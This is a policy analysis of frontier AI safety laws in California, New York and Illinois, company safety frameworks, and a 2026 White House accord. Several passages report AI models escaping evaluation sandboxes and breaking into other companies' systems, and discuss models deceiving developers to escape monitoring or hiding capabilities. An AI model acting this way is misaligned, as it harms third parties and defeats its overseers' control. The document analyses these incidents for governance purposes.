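A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, according to the law's text as published on AGORA. The topics include the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The law leaves the developer to decide how to handle each topic. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the developer does not have to use any.

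The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The summary can appear in the "system card" or "model card" that companies already tend to publish with new models. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

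Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

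The right to revise a framework limits what this penalty can achieve. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Releasing a model in March without the test would break the law. But if the developer had removed the promise in February, the release would be lawful, provided it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The public could see and criticise the change, but the state could not fine the developer for skipping the test.

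The number of companies the law covers is also uncertain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicted that it would apply to between five and eight, but also said that no model had yet reached the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, however, cites estimates that three models, from xAI and OpenAI, had passed it by May 2026. Such figures are uncertain because developers often don't disclose how much computing they use.

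### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that it makes companies' promises binding without restricting a technology that legislators do not yet understand well. Brookings points out that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, so a developer no longer gains an advantage by breaking its promises. Publishing the frameworks also gives researchers and legislators evidence for later rules. The law is stricter than the EU's on publication, because anyone can read the frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the final version and said it largely matched the company's existing practice.

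Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law is a good first step for transparency but argues that it would be far too weak as a national standard. Nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks, so the attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law also sets no minimum standard for the frameworks, so a company could publish one saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company discovers a catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using, the law itself does not require it to reduce that risk. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

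Other critics consider the law too burdensome. They argue that paperwork will slow innovation, and some investors fear that large companies will pass the costs on to start-ups through contracts. Developers might also keep a model just below the computing threshold to avoid the law. OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, but they stressed the need for one national law instead of different rules in each state. The direct cost of California's law is probably small for companies of this size that already publish similar documents, but complying with many different state laws could cost them much more.

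Supporters of SB 53 and critics who want a stronger law mostly agree on what it requires but disagree about how much publicity can achieve. Releases of some toxic chemicals fell after American factories had to start reporting them in 1987, so publicity may sometimes change behaviour even when the disclosure law sets no limits. But the public can't compare AI companies' safety frameworks as easily as tonnes of a chemical from one year to the next, because it takes an expert to tell whether one company's threshold for biological risk is stricter than another's.

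### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and its original text was much stricter than SB 53. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

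The ban would have let courts decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A developer could have followed its own framework and still lost in court, as the tug owners in *The T. J. Hooper* did despite following the custom of their trade.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with text taken largely from SB 53. It repeated California's finding that voluntary frameworks were already a best practice, but left out the original act's ban on risky releases and its separate duty to put safeguards in place.

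New York kept or added a few stricter rules. Developers must describe their approach "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law, and the codified text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), authorizes that office to make rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that California's legislators considered letting the attorney general change SB 53's main definitions but removed that power. New York's law may therefore be easier to update, although it started from almost the same text.

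### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia (2026). The governor signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share the "same core regulatory template". Illinois requires a framework to cover the same ten topics as California does.

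The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual independent audit from 2028, which no other state requires. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

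METR explains that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. If a developer sets a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities and its models never reach it, the auditor can confirm compliance without considering whether the threshold made sense. The audit therefore addresses the complaint that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, but not the complaint that they can promise very little.

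### What the laws added and what they left to companies

| Comparison point | Voluntary frameworks and Seoul commitments | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Trigger | The developer decides | Usually more than 10^25 calculations | More than 10^26 calculations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
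| Coverage | Severe risks that the developer selects | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI | As in California | As in California |
| Outside review | Optional | AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model | No audit; the state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | As in California | Adds a yearly audit from 2028 |
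| Publication | The framework | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and a report on each model | As in California, with more detail | Adds a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| Consequence of a bad result | The developer promises safeguards or no release | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable; the Commission can intervene | Whatever the developer's framework says | As in California | As in California |
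| Consequence of a breach | None in law | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Apart from penalties, the most important additions are incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government could learn from both about problems that a company would rather not disclose. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a danger or a breach of the law, if those employees work on serious risks. New York removed a similar protection from an early version of its bill.

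State laws define incidents narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU Code, a signatory must report a serious breach of this kind within five days, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The original RAISE Act would also have covered a theft that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The states require a report before any harm occurs in one case, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

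The state laws restrict the release of models less than the Seoul commitments did. Signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. The state laws bind a developer to that promise only while it is in the developer's framework, and the developer can remove it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development. In April 2026, it chose to offer its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently.

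### What legislators rejected

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both passed their legislatures, so their stricter duties were more than bargaining positions in a first draft.

| Proposal | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Vetoed; absent from the three state laws |
| Safeguards before training begins | SB 1047 | Vetoed; absent from the three state laws |
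| Customer checks by computing firms | SB 1047 | Vetoed; absent from the three state laws |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Vetoed in California; repealed in New York |
| Independent audits | SB 1047, a draft of SB 53 and an early version of RAISE | Dropped in both states; required in Illinois from 2028 |
| Higher maximum fines | SB 1047, a draft of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act | Reduced to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |

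By this standard all three laws are weak. The duties that lawmakers dropped include every one that would have let a state decide for itself whether a model was safe enough to release. Lawmakers restored only the audit, which is a process duty.

### Why the laws look so alike

One explanation is that legislators copied what companies were already doing. The findings in the California and New York laws suggest this, and all three states let companies use their existing model cards to comply. In 2025, Anthropic also published a proposal for a disclosure-based law, intended for legislators at any level of government.

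Some parts of the laws were not copied from the companies. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and the companies' promises in Seoul did not include reporting incidents to a government within a fixed time. The companies also did not lead the campaign for SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Multinational companies had campaigned for a duty close to their own practice in Britain's Modern Slavery Act, but in California groups that wanted regulation used company practice as a starting point, perhaps because the companies could hardly call it unworkable.

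CSIS prefers a second explanation, that governments, researchers and companies developed the rules together between 2023 and 2025. Many of the same people worked on rules in more than one place. Bengio backed SB 1047 and then worked on the EU Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the California experts' report. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same few companies commented on all of them. This explains well why European and American rules cover similar topics and use similar definitions. It explains less well how strict the laws turned out to be, because the people involved disagreed about that, and Bengio, for example, had supported the much stricter SB 1047.

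The third explanation is that lobbying and vetoes removed requirements that went beyond disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators then took the audit requirement out of SB 53, and Hochul agreed to sign only a milder RAISE Act. Industry had opposed the stricter duties in both states. CSIS thinks the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", as bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's change a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", after California's capital.

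The order of events fits this third account, but it does not show how much the lobbying mattered. Both governors may have shared some of industry's concerns without persuasion. The account also doesn't easily explain Illinois, where legislators approved the audit requirement almost unanimously eight months after California dropped it. In the meantime, Mythos had raised concern about AI risks, even in a White House that opposed state AI laws. The audit requirement may also have been easier to adopt than in 2025, since two other states had already settled the rest of the text.

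Each explanation accounts for a different part of the laws. Company practice supplied the framework itself, while officials and researchers contributed many of the definitions and reporting duties. Opposition from industry and two governors probably limited how far the laws went. California's legislature passed SB 1047 when very few companies had a framework, which complicates any claim that legislatures needed voluntary frameworks before they would act. By 2025 many more companies had published frameworks, which may have made it easier for a governor to sign a law that required them.

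## What did companies do once their safety frameworks were legally binding?

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect on 1 January 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. By the end of February, Anthropic had withdrawn the best-known promise in its policy, to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. The withdrawal did not violate SB 53, because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the law and could have revised that document too.

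### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so Anthropic would have had to stop if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

That promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

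Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose risks are too high | Pause until safeguards are ready, with an exception for competition | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
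| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Could fit two years of past AI progress into one |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reporting | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | Adds a report on overall risk every three to six months |

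The new Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must assess the overall danger in these reports and explain why it decided to go ahead. An outside review is required only if a report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". One goal is to become better at finding ways round its models' safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported in the policy's change log that it had already met two of the goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security.

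Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 limited access to fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200, where previously all staff with regular clearance had access. None of these versions restored the general promise to pause.

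### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that governments and competitors would act once a model crossed a threshold, but an ambiguous result could not persuade them. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet some of the later requirements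 alone. The think tank RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" to meet.

Holden Karnofsky, the early advocate of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he puts more weight on flaws in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have committed Anthropic to a very costly pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Canadian departments had a similar incentive not to find significant environmental effects when such a finding meant paying for a review panel.

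Neither account gives SB 53's legal force as a reason for the change. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. A separate legal document may have made the decision easier, because Anthropic did not need to consider how the attorney general would view the change, but there is no direct evidence of this.

There is some evidence that legislation influenced what Anthropic added. The company writes that the Roadmap's public, non-binding targets draw on the transparency approach it had promoted for AI laws. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies are expected to give the authorities under SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic therefore publishes some material that it could legally share with officials alone.

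### How critics judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They still think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. If Anthropic instead admits to a high risk in a report and justifies the release, it will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

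In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place in January 2026. However, the new policy removed a great deal of what the company had promised to do later.

One critic who had followed the policy closely replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

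Karnofsky had hoped that legislators with enough political will would treat voluntary policies as a minimum and build on them. He now thinks it is much easier for a law to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. By that reasoning, the promise to pause was always going to be hard to write into law, because no company had ever had to carry it out. He wants companies to adopt more safeguards that do not slow them down, so that laws can require them later.

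### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

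Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy, along with references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category there. The compliance framework is therefore broader in this respect, and Anthropic has a reason to keep it that way because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes these dangers.

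In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. The law does not prevent a company from abandoning a safeguard openly, as Anthropic did with the pause.

OpenAI (2026) similarly separated its voluntary and legal frameworks on 28 May. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, and the company's legal department oversees changes to it. In the latter, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. This promise is substantive and California can now enforce it, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

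The other large developers may not have separate legal documents. Longterm Wiki's *xAI* describes xAI's framework as a single policy that also serves to comply with California's SB 53. A mid-2026 comparison by the website TensorFeed listed no separate legal document for Google DeepMind. Neither source is strong. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but it is less clear which document Meta relies on to comply with SB 53.

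A company with separate voluntary and legally required documents can try out a strict new safeguard in the voluntary one without risking a fine if it falls short. It can also withdraw that safeguard without having to publish its reasons, whereas it must publish them within 30 days when it changes the legal document. Outsiders may therefore see more ambitious promises, but fewer that a state can enforce. The law still covers some statements companies make about their voluntary policies, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

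### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that the company rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

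OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework, so the dispute was about its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company had last updated that document in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and had probably not written it with a court in mind.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

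The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in international tests of independent work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

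OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It did not say whether a developer can settle an ambiguity in its framework by explaining it in a report on the day of a model's release.

### A reason to write vague promises

The fine for breaking a framework depends on how serious the violation is (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer can reduce its chance of a fine by promising less or by wording the same promise more loosely.

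Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside evaluators 20 days with every new model, while a competitor promises them time "where appropriate". If both give the evaluators 15 days, only the first has broken the law. That developer then has a good reason to copy its competitor's wording when it next revises its framework.

Companies had reasons to prefer flexible wording even before they could be fined. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to several small breaches of its own policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The law gives companies another reason, because a similar admission about a legally binding framework could now be evidence of a violation.

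OpenAI's governance framework is consistent with that incentive. In it, the company promises "appropriate" safety measures and says it "may" ask outside experts for advice, but it doesn't specify which safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. The disputed rule in the Preparedness Framework was more specific. One document isn't enough to show that fear of fines shaped the wording, and this one is a public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU.

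Companies also have reasons to make their frameworks precise. Those that signed the EU Code must define risk levels by measurable capabilities. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, so it may worry more about how a vague framework looks to customers and the public.

### An incident the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had intruded into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to California. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that also fell outside the law's reporting requirement.

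KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not require OpenAI to report the escape. Most of the law's reporting duties did not apply because nobody was hurt. The duty to report a model's deception can apply before any harm occurs, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability.

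The second reason is open to argument, because OpenAI had not asked its models to attack another company. But a prosecutor would also have had to show that the incident made a catastrophe more likely, which would probably have been difficult. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to a state office, not to the public. From January 2027, that office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies, according to the California Legislature.

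Legislators largely wrote the reporting duty and its definitions themselves, so this gap did not come from the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's internal incident-response plan covers a wider range of events than the law requires it to report.

The gap therefore came from how California drafted its law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed. KQED reports that industry pressure softened SB 53, but that doesn't show who wanted this particular definition. Legislators had considered models used inside companies, since developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using them. But they required reports of actual incidents only in much more extreme cases.

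### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

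OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. It later backed the laws in New York and Illinois. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard.

Stricter rules could also hurt OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that smaller developers could not easily afford the extra staff and technology, so the rules would protect established ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often could not afford to comply with rules.

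The theory that leading firms support rules to raise their rivals' costs applies better to large competitors than to start-ups. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, so small companies would face the new costs only if California extended the rules to them. OpenAI had already spent heavily on its own controls, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a law that made its large rivals do the same would remove a disadvantage.

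The incident is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had to answer for an embarrassing failure, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. As one journalist pointed out, supporting a stricter law let OpenAI take credit for responding. Kimura thinks the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary. Calvin welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

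OpenAI, a leading company, was asking California legislators to raise a standard they had set less than a year before. That counts against entrenchment, which predicts that leading companies will defend the existing standard. However, the request was narrow, and no amendment had followed by late August. The Next Web reported that the legislative session was in its final days and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the law stayed the same. The state's first yearly review of some of the law's definitions is due by January 2027, but a new duty to monitor models would require a bill.

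### Did the frameworks get better or worse?

Published ratings give only a partial answer. Researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading companies in its AI Safety Index. In the latest edition, which KQED reported on in July 2026, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits.

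These were among the strongest promises in the voluntary frameworks, so losing them matters. But the two ratings measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether overall quality rose or fell. Anthropic's policy became weaker on when to stop but stronger on what the company publishes about its risks. OpenAI now publishes a legal framework that did not exist at the time of the earlier scoring.

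It is also unclear whether the laws caused the weakening. California's law never required a promise to pause, and Anthropic's reasons had more to do with competition and unclear test results. A better test would be to apply the 2025 criteria again and score each company's voluntary and legal documents separately. If the laws have encouraged vague promises, the legal documents should score lower on specificity than the voluntary ones, and companies that use a single document for both purposes should have made it less specific since 2025.

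## Are the 2026 White House commitments delaying a federal AI law or preparing one?

The federal government relied on voluntary commitments while three states were writing safety frameworks into law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on how the companies would check their most capable models. It carries no penalties and leaves open whether Congress should later make the checks compulsory. The evidence so far suggests that the accord is delaying a federal law more than preparing one, but Trump's opposition to AI legislation better explains why no such law exists.

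### The accord and its deadlines

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft. He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

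Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company made four commitments:

- to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, for example for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that stop the models from hacking into other systems
- to empower an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
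- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the auditor's reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it. Germany's 2016 plan for supply chains was much firmer, with a deadline and a threat of legislation.

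Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord originally set no dates. A White House task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), agreed on some with the companies, and the White House published them on 3 December (listed in Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum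 internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Federal policy before the accord

The Trump administration had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws, as CSIS explains. This pre-emption would affect the state laws on safety frameworks even if the national law required little of developers.

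The administration came closest to compulsory review after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. In May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process in which companies would release models only after proving them safe. But the order Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary way for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

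The government could still act forcefully when it wanted to. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, CSIS reports. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August the government agreed another voluntary framework with the leading companies but kept the text private. Outsiders therefore cannot compare that framework with any law that follows.

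Congress was considering stricter proposals. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing advanced AI models.

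By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). By early December, no bill that would require frontier developers to undergo audits or review had become law. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

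The Obernolte–Trahan draft ran into trouble almost four months before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused that trouble. The draft shows that some legislators were already considering mandatory audits when the companies offered voluntary ones.

### What came of the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried something similar under President Biden. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI had signed in 2023.

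The average score in the study by Wang and colleagues was 53%, but at least one company had a perfect score on six of the eight commitments, so most of the promises were achievable. The six highest-scoring companies all scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. They were also among the first seven to sign. Early signing may reflect greater commitment, but these companies also built more of the models the promises covered and so had more to report.

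The study could not show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies might have done the same testing without them, and the White House created no system for monitoring progress. Wang and colleagues recommended that in future companies report what they had done to meet each commitment, for instance after six months. They also wanted more precise wording and promises suited to each company's business. The 2026 accord has a narrower group of signatories and a task force that meets with them, but its wording is still broad and it does not require a public progress report.

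The 2023 commitments did not lead to a federal statute, but three months after the first signing, the Biden administration issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump later rescinded the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

This history is weak evidence for either reading of the new accord. Voluntary promises did not stop Biden from imposing duties soon afterwards, but his administration, unlike Trump's, wanted to regulate AI and might have issued the order without the promises.

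### Evidence that the accord is delaying a law

The timing fits an attempt to delay a federal AI law. The companies signed the commitments together five weeks before the midterm elections, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

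Officials also presented cooperation as an alternative to regulation. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump said the companies understood they had to "self-police" and rejected calls for guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete and consensus was "elusive". Duball calls the accord a stopgap while Trump opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

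But the accord can forestall a law only if one would otherwise be enacted. If Trump would have vetoed any such law, the accord may just have filled the gap, like the voluntary climate programmes that followed the defeat of Clinton's energy tax. It could still make a veto harder to override, which takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. Republicans uneasy about AI might otherwise break with the president, and the accord gives them a reason not to.

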